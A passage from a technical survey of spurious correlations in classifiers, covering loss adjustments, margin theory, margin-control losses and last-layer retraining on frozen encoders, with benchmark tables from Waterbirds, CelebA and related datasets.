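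Unequal class sizes cause a related problem by shifting the head's intercept instead of its direction. Suppose a single feature is normal with mean −4 in a class of 10,000 examples and mean 4 in a class of 100. The maximum-margin boundary then lies near 0.70 instead of 0, on the small class's side, and subsampling brings it back to about 0. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that subsampling does not reliably help when the classes are uniform, because in at least about one in sixteen training sets it does not lower the worst-class error.

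They also tested subsampling on the last layer of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on each image benchmark. They compared ERM with a last layer refitted on group-balanced data, first using all 2,048 features and then using only the four directions of largest variance, which account for about 99% of the variance.

| Benchmark and features | ERM, worst group, % | Subsampled, worst group, % |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all features | 63 | 88 |
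| Waterbirds, four directions | 66 | 89 |
| CelebA, all features | 36 | 83 |
| CelebA, four directions | 40 | 83 |

Memorisation in the head can't easily explain the results with four directions. A linear head on four coordinates has almost no room to fit individual images through their noise, yet it failed as badly as the head on 2,048. But the encoder may have memorised minority images during fine-tuning and encoded what it memorised in the directions of largest variance. The results also don't establish the tail argument, which assumes separable data. If the four-dimensional features are not separable, the effect of group sizes on the average loss would make the ERM head fail regardless of the tails.

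### Additive and multiplicative adjustments

Discarding 95% of a data set is wasteful if a change to the loss can have the same effect. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, worked out which changes survive on separable data. They compared two existing kinds of adjustment to the logistic loss, each with one parameter per group g:

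- additive: log(1 + e^(ι_g − y(w·x))),
- multiplicative: log(1 + e^(−Δ_g·y(w·x))).

Their vector-scaling loss combines the two with an ordinary weight ω_g:

ω_g · log(1 + e^(ι_g − Δ_g·y(w·x))).

When scores are large, this is close to ω_g·e^(ι_g)·e^(−Δ_g·score). The additive term has become a constant factor, exactly like a weight, and it fades in the same way. The factor Δ_g multiplies the score itself, so its influence does not fade as scores grow. If every majority example has Δ_maj and every minority example Δ_min, the direction of the head converges to the solution of

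minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for majority points and yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ δ for minority points,

with δ = Δ_maj/Δ_min. Kini and colleagues proved this for any separable data, first for margins that differ by class and then for margins that differ by group. The weights ω and the additive terms ι drop out of the limit.

A value of δ above 1 gives the minority the larger margin, which is the remedy for geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues had suggested. For the points (0.25, 1) and (1, −1), the solution is

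w_core = 0.8(1 + δ), w_spu = 0.8 − 0.2δ,

for δ up to 4 and somewhat beyond. Ordinary training has δ = 1 and gives (1.6, 0.6). With δ = 2 the head is (2.4, 0.4), and with δ = 4 it is (4, 0), which uses the core feature alone. Above 4 the spurious weight turns negative, and majority examples with small core values are the ones at risk. The best δ here equals ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖, the ratio that defines the geometric skew. No one knows this ratio in advance for a real encoder, so in practice people have to tune δ on validation data with group labels.

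The multiplicative adjustment initially moves training in the wrong direction. A larger margin for the minority requires a smaller Δ_min, but while all scores are near zero, Δ_g acts as an ordinary weight. With δ = 4, each minority example starts with a quarter of a majority example's gradient. Additive terms can offset this because they matter most at the start. In an experiment with 100 synthetic examples, 10% of them from the minority class, the combined loss reached a low balanced error (the average of the two classes' error rates) orders of magnitude sooner than the multiplicative loss alone. The combined and multiplicative losses both approached the head with unequal margins, while the additive loss approached the ordinary maximum-margin head.

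On Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs, long after it fitted the training set, and set Δ_g by a fixed formula that gave the smallest group about 3.5 times the margin of the largest. They averaged results over ten runs. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with the ordinary loss, 70.1% with additive terms, 75.4% with multiplicative ones and 76.7% with both. Adding the multiplicative factors to group DRO raised its worst-group accuracy from 75.2% to 79.9%. Results varied by about two points between runs, so the gain from additive terms could be chance, but the gain from multiplicative ones is too large to be. The ranking matches the theorem, although the whole network was trained rather than only the linear head.

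### Weights on data that are not separable

Early in 2021, a draft by Kini and colleagues noted that weights and additive terms do help to balance the errors when a linear head cannot separate the data. The loss then has a finite minimum, and weights change where it lies. In their synthetic experiment on such data, the additive loss could outperform the multiplicative one.

Stromberg and colleagues argued that last-layer retraining often falls into this case, because people refit the layer on a limited held-out set that no linear head separates. They studied unequal classes, not spurious features. In their model, the two classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ with variance 1 in every direction, and the minority class makes up a fraction π of the n examples. They minimised the squared loss (score − 1)²/2 with a weight ρ on minority examples. They let n and the number of features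 d grow together, with the ratio κ = d/n fixed below 1.

With many more examples than features, the best weight is the ratio of class sizes, r = (1 − π)/π. Stromberg and colleagues showed that for larger κ the two classes have equal errors at

ρ = r + (r − 1)·κ/(2π − κ).

The extra term grows with κ because a head with more features can fit more of the noise in the minority examples. Fitting that noise shrinks their training loss, so any given weight has less effect. This ρ minimises the worst-class error as long as increasing the weight always lowers the minority error and raises the majority error, as it did in the simulations.

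The formula holds only if κ is less than 2π, that is, if the number of features is less than twice the number of minority examples, which is the size of the training set after subsampling. Beyond this point no weight equalises the errors, and the best choice is to make the weight as large as possible.

Subsampling fits into the same equations, as a balanced problem with κ/(2π) features per example. One of their synthetic settings has κ = 0.2, π = 0.2 and a distance of 2 from each class centre to the origin. Solving the equations for it gives these errors:

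| Training | Minority error, % | Majority error, % |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| Weight 4 (ratio of class sizes) | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Weight 7 (formula) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Subsampling | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Weighting clearly beats subsampling here, whereas subsampling does better on separable data, because discarding examples leaves too few to estimate the head's direction. Stromberg and colleagues write that the formula's weight strongly outperforms the ratio of class sizes in this setting, but their equations give an improvement of only about 0.2 points in worst-class error. Any sensible weight provides most of the benefit.

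They tested the formula by fine-tuning a ResNet-34 and refitting its last layer on validation subsets of different sizes, ten times for each size. The tasks were recognising straight hair in CelebA (21% of images) and telling aeroplanes (9%) from trucks (91%) in CIFAR-10. Counting every feature in the last layer would have made κ far too large, so they counted only the directions needed to capture 99% of the variance, which were three for CelebA and two for CIFAR-10.

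With 20 retraining images, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 for CelebA and 21 for CIFAR-10, while the ratios of class sizes are 3.8 and 10. In both tasks the best weight in practice grew as the retraining set shrank, as predicted, and the formula's weight gave a lower worst-class error than the ratio of class sizes. The CIFAR-10 result is noisy because 20 images include only one or two aeroplanes. With 1,000 CelebA images, the two weights are nearly equal and neither was the best, which Stromberg and colleagues suspected was due to a small difference between the validation and test images.

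A standard ResNet-34 supplies 512 features, enough for a linear head to fit 20 images exactly, and weights have no effect once the fit is exact. Weights did have an effect on these small sets, so if the refitted layer was that wide, the heads must have stopped short of an exact fit, probably because training makes very slow progress along directions with little variance. Whether weights help a retrained head may therefore depend less on how many features the encoder supplies than on how many vary enough for training to use them.

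## 2022–2023: Is the maximum margin itself at fault?

A head trained with subsampling or unequal margins still separates every example in its training set. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) argued in *Malign Overfitting* that this separation causes the failure. In their model, every rule that separates the training data with a given margin relies on the spurious feature. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead blamed the maximum margin in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their model, the maximum-margin head favours the spurious feature even though the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the head has fewer features than examples.

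### Two environments

The training data of Wald and colleagues come from two environments, for example two hospitals. An example with label y has the features

x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise.

Here μ_c is the core direction, μ_s is a spurious direction perpendicular to it, and the noise is normal with variance σ² in each of the d features. The number θ, between −1 and 1, depends on the environment. In the first environment θ₁ = 1, so the spurious direction points to the correct class. In the second, θ₂ might be 0, so the spurious direction carries no information about the label. A new environment can have any θ down to −1, where the spurious direction points to the wrong class. A head's robust error is its error rate in the worst environment.

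The learning rule knows which environment each training example came from, so in principle it could compare the two and ignore whatever differs.

Wald and colleagues compare heads across dimensions using a normalised margin. This is the smallest score on the correct side, divided by the length of the weight vector and by √(σ²d), the typical length of an example's noise.

### The impossibility theorem

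The theorem takes as given the sample sizes N₁ and N₂ (at least 66 each), a margin γ of at most 1/(4√N) with N = N₁ + N₂, a target error ε, and a θ₂ above −N₁γ/√(288N₂). For any such choice there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension d > N for which, each with probability at least 99%,

- a two-stage rule, described below, finds a head with robust error below ε,
- the average of the vectors y·x separates the training data with a normalised margin above 1/(4√N),
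- any head that a rule learns from the data, and that separates them with normalised margin γ, has a robust error of at least 1/2.

If ε is below 1/(100N), the core direction μ_c separates the data with probability above 99% and is therefore a good separating head. But the two directions are random in the theorem, and the data contain too little information to distinguish μ_c from the many other directions that also separate them.

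The dimension has to be very large. With noise variance 1/d, the proof sets r_s², the squared length of μ_s, in proportion to 1/N, and r_c², the squared length of μ_c, in proportion to r_s²/(1 + √N₂/(N₁γ)). Up to constants, d must then be at least the largest of

N², N/(γ²N₁²r_c²), q²/(N_min·r_c⁴) and 1/(N_min²·r_c⁴),

where N_min is the smaller sample size and q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. For a training set the size of Waterbirds, N² alone is about 23 million, against the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50.

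The condition on θ₂ also matters. With environments of 800 and 100 examples and the largest allowed margin, θ₂ must be above about −0.04. If θ₂ = −1, meaning the spurious feature always disagrees with the label in the second environment, as it does in a minority group, the first environment must be more than 4,600 times as large as the second. The second needs at least 66 examples, so the first needs more than 300,000.

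### Why a separating head picks up the spurious direction

Set σ² = 1/d, so that each noise vector has a length of about 1. A weight vector can have a part at right angles to all the training examples, but the data say almost nothing about how μ_c and μ_s lie in that space. In high dimensions this part therefore hardly changes the head's response to either direction. What remains is a combination of training examples,

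w = Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ,

the same form as the noise weights in the 2020 model. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of βᵢ over the two environments, then

w·μ_c ≈ r_c²(S₁ + S₂) and w·μ_s ≈ r_s²(S₁ + θ₂S₂).

When w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c, the average score for the correct class is zero or negative in an environment with θ = −1, so the head misclassifies at least half of the examples in that environment.

Separation forces S₁ to be large. The two signals are so weak that examples reach the margin mostly through their own noise. For a weight vector of length 1, this requires S₁ to be at least of the order of N₁γ. The same length keeps S₂ at or below about √N₂. With θ₂ = 0, the ratio of w·μ_s to w·μ_c is then at least about

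(r_s²/r_c²) / (1 + √N₂/(N₁γ)),

up to a constant factor, and a strong enough spurious signal pushes it above 1.

With N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100, θ₂ = 0 and a spurious signal twice as long as the core signal, a head that weights all examples equally has a ratio of 4 × 800/900, or about 3.6. Under the same approximations, a head can bring the ratio below 1 by memorising the second environment heavily and barely separating the first, but its margin is then less than about an eighth of the largest possible. Ruling out such heads too requires a weaker core signal and a larger d. The theorem therefore proves that for every margin, however small, there is a problem in which all heads with that margin fail, but it does not prove that every separating head fails in one fixed problem.

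### A rule that does not separate the data

The two-stage rule splits each environment's examples in half. On one half, it averages y·x within each environment, giving two heads, w₁ and w₂. On the other half, it fits only two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and returns the head v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. It considers only pairs that give positive examples the same average score in both environments, scaled so that the larger of |v₁| and |v₂| is 1. Among these, it picks the pair with the highest total of y times the score.

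With unlimited data, this constraint amounts to v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0, which cancels the spurious direction. If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.5, the rule gives v₁ = −0.5 and v₂ = 1. The spurious parts sum to −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and half of the core part remains. The second stage has too few parameters to memorise its data, so the constraint still holds approximately on new data. The guarantee holds only if θ₁ and θ₂ differ, because otherwise nothing distinguishes the spurious direction from the core one.

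Wald and colleagues simulated the example above (800 and 100 examples, θ₂ = 0) with growing d. They trained heads with ERM, group DRO and four penalties on differences between environments. In low dimensions, group DRO and the penalties had a much lower robust error than ERM. Once d was large enough for the heads to fit every training example, their advantage shrank, and one of the penalties, IRMv1, did practically the same as ERM. The two-stage rule did not separate the data and stayed robust as d grew.

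They also tested heads on a frozen encoder, using random features computed from a fixed ResNet-18 on Waterbirds. They measured how much the false negative rate, the share of positive examples that the head misses, differed between the two backgrounds. A penalty on this difference reduced it until the head had about 1,000 features and began to fit all the training images, and had no effect beyond that. With the two-stage rule, the penalty reduced the difference by about 20% on average at every size. This gain is modest, and the version they tested used the same images in both stages. The better evidence for the theory is that the penalty stopped working once the head could separate the training images. This happened at about one feature for every five images, far below the dimensions in the theorem.

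### A perfect core feature and a larger spurious one

Puli and colleagues asked whether the maximum margin can fail when nothing is wrong with the core feature. Each example in their model has the features

x = (B·a, y, noise),

where the core coordinate equals the label exactly, the spurious attribute a agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, B is larger than 1, and the other d − 2 coordinates are independent standard normal noise.

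They trained a linear head by ERM on 1,000 examples with d = 300, B = 10 and p = 0.9, then tested it on data in which the attribute agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The head fitted every training example, and its loss fell to about 10⁻⁹. On the test data it correctly classified about 90% of majority examples and 30% of minority examples, and its overall accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

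Their first theorem concerns the maximum-margin head. Let k be the number of minority examples among n, and suppose that n is large enough, k < n/10, d ≥ C₁k·ln(3n) and B > C₂√(d/k). Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the spurious coordinate contributes more to the score than the core coordinate does. When this happens, the head misclassifies more than half of new minority examples on average.

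The proof compares norms. A spurious weight of about 1/B gives majority examples a score of 1 and minority examples −1. As in the 2020 proof, the head corrects the minority by memorising it, which here takes noise weights with a squared norm of about 4k/d. Including the spurious weight and an allowance for random overlap between noise vectors, the total squared norm stays below about 6.6k/d, and every head that relies more on the core coordinate needs more than that. Because the core coordinate has size 1 while a noise vector has length √d, even a perfect core feature can require more norm to raise the score.

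The conditions don't require d to exceed n, because they depend on the number of noise features per minority example. If the minority is small enough, d can be below n, which is the case Puli and colleagues wanted. But the proof's constant C₁ is about 5.6 million, so having d < n requires about 110 million training examples even with a single minority example.

### How many features the maximum margin needs

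A standard formula for linear classifiers on normal noise gives more useful numbers when n and d are both large. Let v be the core coordinate's contribution to a score, u the amount that the spurious coordinate adds for the majority and subtracts for the minority, and R the length of the noise weights. The noise can lift every training score to 1 if

n_maj·E[(1 − v − u + RG)₊²] + n_min·E[(1 − v + u + RG)₊²] ≤ R²d,

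where G is a standard normal variable, E is the average over G, and the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. The maximum-margin head minimises v² + (u/B)² + R² under this condition. For large B, its spurious contribution overtakes the core contribution at the following sizes.

| Minority share | Noise features per training example |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.39 |
| 1% | 0.09 |

The maximum margin can therefore favour a spurious feature at quite ordinary sizes, even without overparameterisation. The thresholds apply when each noise coordinate varies as much as the core coordinate, and smaller noise would raise them.

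The experiment had 0.3 features per example and a 10% minority. For these values, the formula gives a maximum-margin head with a core contribution of about 0.99 and a spurious contribution of about 0.09, which would classify almost every new minority example correctly. The trained head got 30% of them right, so it was far from the maximum margin, either because training converges slowly or because the optimiser leads elsewhere. A head can separate these data using only the spurious coordinate and noise once there are about 0.26 features per example. At 0.3, this takes about ten times the norm of the core-only head, but the training loss can become tiny along the way. Puli and colleagues also report a run with d = 200, which is below the threshold of 0.26 features per example, in which the head reached 100% test accuracy.

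The formula fits better in a run with d = 800 and a very weak weight penalty. In this setting, the maximum-margin head should misclassify slightly more than half of new minority examples and get about half of the test set right. The penalised head's test accuracy was about 50%, higher than without the penalty. The theorem correctly describes the maximum margin, but the failure at d = 300 shows how the head behaves before training reaches it.

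### The same score for every example

Puli and colleagues proposed aiming for uniform margins instead of maximizing the smallest margin, meaning that every training example should have the same score on its correct side. A weight of b on the core coordinate alone achieves this by giving every example a score of b. The maximum-margin problem only requires every score to be at least 1, so majority scores can rise far above minority scores without penalty. The logistic loss even keeps falling as those scores grow.

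Their second theorem states that if d < n, the only linear head with uniform margins in this model has weight b on the core coordinate and zero on everything else. Each training example gives one equation, so there are more equations than weights. Because the noise vectors are random, the equations can all hold only if the noise weights are zero. The majority equations then reduce to v + u = b and the minority equations to v − u = b, so v = b and u = 0.

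Puli and colleagues acknowledge that many heads have uniform margins when there are more features than examples. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the one with the smallest norm, at least when it fits the common target exactly. With a 10% minority and a large B, this head relies more on the spurious coordinate than on the core one once d exceeds about 1.45n. Uniform margins therefore only raise the threshold from 0.74 features per example to 1.45.

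### Margin-control losses

To bring margins together by gradient descent, Puli and colleagues use losses that fall as a score rises to some threshold and increase beyond it. They call this margin control. Write m for an example's score on its correct side and ℓ(m) for its logistic loss. The four losses are

- damped: ℓ(m·(1 − s(m/T))), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),
- stitched: ℓ(m) for m up to a threshold c, and ℓ(2c − m) above it,
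- log penalty: ℓ(m) + λ·log(1 + m²),
- squared penalty: ℓ(m) + λm².

The damped loss is lowest at a score of 1.278T, where the argument of ℓ peaks at 0.278T. The squared penalty is spectral decoupling, the output penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed to counter gradient starvation. Their theory assumes that training examples are nearly orthogonal to each other. That assumption fails here because, with B = 10, two examples with the same label and attribute have an inner product of 101 before noise. Puli and colleagues instead attribute the penalty's success in this model to uniform margins.

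On the data with d = 300, the margin-control losses brought the linear head to perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy, three of them within 5,000 passes. On similar data, a network with 200 hidden units also reached 100% test accuracy under margin control, compared with less than 40% under ERM.

The benchmark results come from fine-tuning every layer of a pretrained ResNet-50 or BERT, not from training heads on frozen encoders. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs. In each cell, the first number comes from tuning with group labels in the validation set and the second from tuning with class labels only. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first network misclassifies. Correct-n-Contrast uses a first network to guess the groups, then pulls together the features of examples with the same label.

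| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0 / 60.0 | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Damped loss | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched loss | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Log penalty | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
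| Squared penalty | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

All four losses beat ERM on every benchmark, and their lead is clearest without group labels. As with the output penalty's earlier CelebA result, some of that lead may come from a shifted boundary between the classes, because each class again had its own tuned settings. The ERM baseline was also weak on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues had reached 85.5% there with ERM and a wider search, more than any method in the table.

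ERM's results depended heavily on the learning rate and weight penalty. On CelebA, ERM exceeded 60% with only two of eight combinations, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight. In the best ERM run, majority and minority losses were both about 0.4 at the chosen stopping point. Puli and colleagues suggest that large learning rates and penalties make training unstable, which keeps the margins from growing, as margin control does. This would also explain why careful tuning helped ERM so much in Idrissi and colleagues' work, though the evidence is two sets of loss curves.

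### Noise in the core feature

The impossibility argument of Wald and colleagues applies to any separating rule, even one that knows the environments, but it requires far more features than examples. Puli and colleagues' argument allows fewer features than examples, though it covers only the maximum margin. The two models also differ in the strength of the core signal. With noise vectors of length 1, its squared length is below 1/N in the first model and about 1/d in the second, which is larger than 1/n when d < n.

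Another difference, Puli and colleagues stress, is that Wald and colleagues' core feature is noisy, so the best classifier for the training distribution also uses the spurious feature, as in the 2020 model. This is right in principle, but Wald and colleagues can make the core direction accurate enough to separate all the training data, in which case the spurious feature adds almost nothing to the best prediction. Noise matters much more for uniform margins, because their guarantee requires the core coordinate to equal the label exactly.

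Suppose the core coordinate is y plus normal noise with standard deviation s, the spurious attribute agrees with the label in 90% of examples, and there are unlimited data and no other features. Then no head gives every example the same score. The head that comes closest minimises the average squared distance of the scores from a common target, as the squared penalty roughly does when λ is large. The table compares the errors on new minority examples.

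| Noise s | Core feature only, % | ERM, % | Closest to uniform margins, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 18.7 |
| 1 | 15.9 | 53.9 | 88.9 |

When the core feature is noisy, evening out the scores harms the minority more than ERM does, because the core feature alone gives uneven scores and the spurious feature helps to even them out. The same objection applies to tasks with a geometric skew, where the core feature always predicts the label but some examples lie closer to the boundary than others.

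Real labels are also noisy. Puli and colleagues trained a network with the damped loss on 5,000 CelebA images with groups of equal size, so that hair colour had no spurious correlate. The network reached 89% worst-group accuracy, and many of its apparent errors were photos of blond people mislabelled as not blond. Margin control beat ERM on CelebA despite these labels, but Puli and colleagues left open how uniform margins behave in general when the core feature does not determine the label.

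## 2022–2025: Retraining the head on frozen encoders

If the encoder already represents the bird's shape and the head gives the background too much weight, training a new head on the same encoder should fix the classifier. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this on real image and text encoders. On all four benchmarks, a new head recovered much of the accuracy that minority groups had lost. Later studies found cases where changing the head alone is not enough because the last hidden layer no longer holds a usable core feature.

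### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues called their version of last-layer retraining deep feature reweighting. It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the original, unbalanced training set, without group labels.
2. Freeze the network, discard its final layer and compute the features of held-out examples whose groups are known.
3. Subsample these examples to balance the groups.
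4. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, then fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the ten heads.

The held-out examples came from each benchmark's validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues had to tune only the strength of the penalty, which they chose by fitting on half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted on the whole set. The encoders were the language model BERT and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

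The table gives test accuracy in per cent. CivilComments has the sixteen overlapping groups here.

| Benchmark | ERM, worst group | New head, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | New head, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

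The new head roughly matched group DRO on three benchmarks and trailed it by three points on MultiNLI. It needs group labels only for the validation set, while group DRO also needs them for the training set. However, the new head learns from the validation examples, which group DRO uses only for tuning. Average accuracy fell because that metric weights the groups by their share of the training set, where the spurious feature helps predict the label.

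On Waterbirds, step 3 leaves about 500 images for 2,048 features, so the new head is still overparameterised. Balancing the groups brought worst-group accuracy to 87.7% without the L1 penalty, and the penalty added another five points. The penalty may help because it gives no advantage to repeated features. Splitting a weight equally over d copies of a feature divides its squared norm by d but leaves the sum of absolute weights unchanged. The smaller squared norm is why the repeated colour features dominated the maximum-margin head in Addepalli and colleagues' example.

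Retraining more of the network did not help. On Waterbirds, retraining the last two layers gave the same 93.1% as retraining the last one, in a separate set of runs, and retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7%. Retraining every layer from scratch on the balanced images gave only 35.6%.

### Removing the background

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the original networks, without refitting their heads, on images that lack the spurious feature. They trained ResNet-50s with ERM on versions of Waterbirds with different background correlations, then tested them on the usual images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent; for grey images, the groups are the two kinds of bird.

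| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background agrees in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background agrees in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background agrees in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained without minority images recognised birds on grey almost as well as the one trained on balanced backgrounds. Its original head therefore already gave useful weight to the bird's shape, but the background could outweigh it. In support of this reading, the score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the linear models of the previous sections.

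In the last row, the network trained only on grey images did about as badly on full images as the network trained at 95%, even though it could not have learned the correlation from Waterbirds. Some errors on minority images may therefore come from the clutter of a real background instead of the correlation.

When the task was to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% at 95% correlation and rose to 93.1% once the birds were removed. The networks thus rely on birds when birds correlate with the label, so they are not inherently biased toward backgrounds.

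### Heads refitted on examples the encoder has seen

The choice of refitting data matters because an encoder may memorise its training examples. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three arrangements, all of which refit the head on a group-balanced set. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder trained on | Head refitted on | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
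| All groups | Training examples | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| No minority groups | Training examples, including the minority | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| All groups | Held-out examples | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

On CelebA, keeping the blond men out of the encoder's training and using them only to refit the head raised worst-group accuracy by more than eight points. An encoder can place a minority image it trained on in a part of feature space where new images of the same kind would not fall, so the head learns from misleading positions. Plots of the Waterbirds features showed the minority groups' training images in different positions from their test images. This shift disappeared when the encoder had not trained on those groups, although accuracy on Waterbirds hardly changed.

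These results show that some of the memorisation happens in the encoder, where the 2020 theory of linear heads does not apply. They also show that an encoder can learn a core feature from majority examples alone. On CivilComments, the encoder trained without minority groups reached 8.4% worst-group accuracy with its original head and 66.5% with the new one.

### Simple features and missing core features

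Shah and colleagues had found that networks ignore a complex feature when a simple one predicts the label perfectly. Kirichenko and colleagues revisited this using images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or a 9 in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in a third. They trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on images whose top half agreed with the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time, then fitted a new head to its last-layer features using balanced data.

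At 95% and 99%, the new head was nearly as accurate as a network trained on only the bottom halves. At 100%, the original networks had zero worst-group accuracy, but a new head still classified the 7s and 9s with about 99% accuracy. It did well on clothing but much worse on cars and trucks.

A new head can reach high accuracy even if training did not teach the network the core feature. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks only to tell 0 from 1, then fitted heads to classify the bottom halves of the images. These heads reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. The encoder trained at 100% correlation beat this control only on 7s and 9s. For clothing and vehicles, the new head may have used only features that happened to transfer from digits.

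The size of the training set also matters. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds without ImageNet pretraining reached only 53.9% worst-group accuracy after its head was refitted, because Waterbirds has too few images for it to learn good features. On CelebA, which is 34 times as large, the same procedure reached 85.0%.

### Robust training mainly changes the head

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used refitted heads to compare the features learned by ERM and group DRO. If group DRO learns better features, its advantage should remain after both networks get new heads fitted in the same way. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO with early stopping. After refitting, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO.

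The same held on the other benchmarks, on satellite photographs and on chest X-rays. No robust training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ERM. The best group DRO networks gained almost nothing from new heads, which suggests that group DRO had already found a nearly optimal weighting of the features. Strong weight penalties had a similar effect. On CelebA, training without a penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest after it.

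In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) froze a ResNet-18 that had been trained on CelebA with group DRO, then fitted an ordinary head on the original, biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, about the same as the 40.0% for an encoder trained with ERM. A separate probe still predicted gender from the group DRO features with 92.5% accuracy.

They then added a penalty during the encoder's training that pulls together the average features of men and women with the same hair colour. The biased head's worst-group accuracy rose to 64.1%, and the probe's accuracy fell to 72.2%. This is direct evidence that changing an encoder can reduce how much a later head relies on the spurious feature, whereas group DRO's robustness did not carry over to a new head. However, the penalty needs gender labels for the training set, and the experiment used one data set and a small network.

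### Architecture and pretraining

The choice of encoder affected worst-group accuracy more than the robust training method did. Izmailov and colleagues trained 236 networks with ERM on four image tasks, varying the architecture and pretraining, and then refit each network's head on balanced data. On every task except the X-ray one, worst-group accuracy after refitting rose almost linearly with the network's ordinary average accuracy. Convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, followed the same trend.

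The best encoder was a large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k (a version of ImageNet with many more classes). After fine-tuning with plain ERM and a new head, it reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

At least on Waterbirds, much of this accuracy was present before fine-tuning. A head trained on features from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 reached 88.2% without fine-tuning the encoder on Waterbirds, and 92.9% with it. For a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues point out that many Waterbirds species are classes in ImageNet-22k, and advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features.

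Results on CelebA depend more on fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 73.1% by training a head on balanced data over an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, 15 points less than after fine-tuning the encoder. A much larger ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 88.3% without any encoder training on CelebA.

Izmailov and colleagues also compared ResNet-50s pretrained with and without labels. Self-supervised methods such as SimCLR, Barlow Twins and DINO train a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. After fine-tuning the encoder and refitting the head, supervised pretraining did best overall, with the self-supervised encoders close behind. The encoders were fine-tuned on the target data first, so this comparison is weak evidence about heads on self-supervised features that stay frozen throughout.

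### When the core feature is noisy

Refitting works only if the encoder keeps enough of the core signal. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) showed in *Freeze then Train* that ERM training can reduce that signal when the core feature predicts the training labels less reliably than the spurious one does. Their model is a regression in which

- the label is y = s + noise of variance σ²_core, where s is the core signal,
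- the spurious feature is y + noise of variance σ²_spu in training, and only the noise at test time.

With unlimited data, the training loss is smallest for the prediction

α·s + (1 − α)·(spurious feature), with α = σ²_spu/(σ²_core + σ²_spu).

An encoder with a single output would learn this mixture, and a new head could only rescale it. The table shows the mean squared error on test data after the best rescaling, assuming s has variance 1.

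| σ²_core | σ²_spu | Core share α | Error after refitting | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

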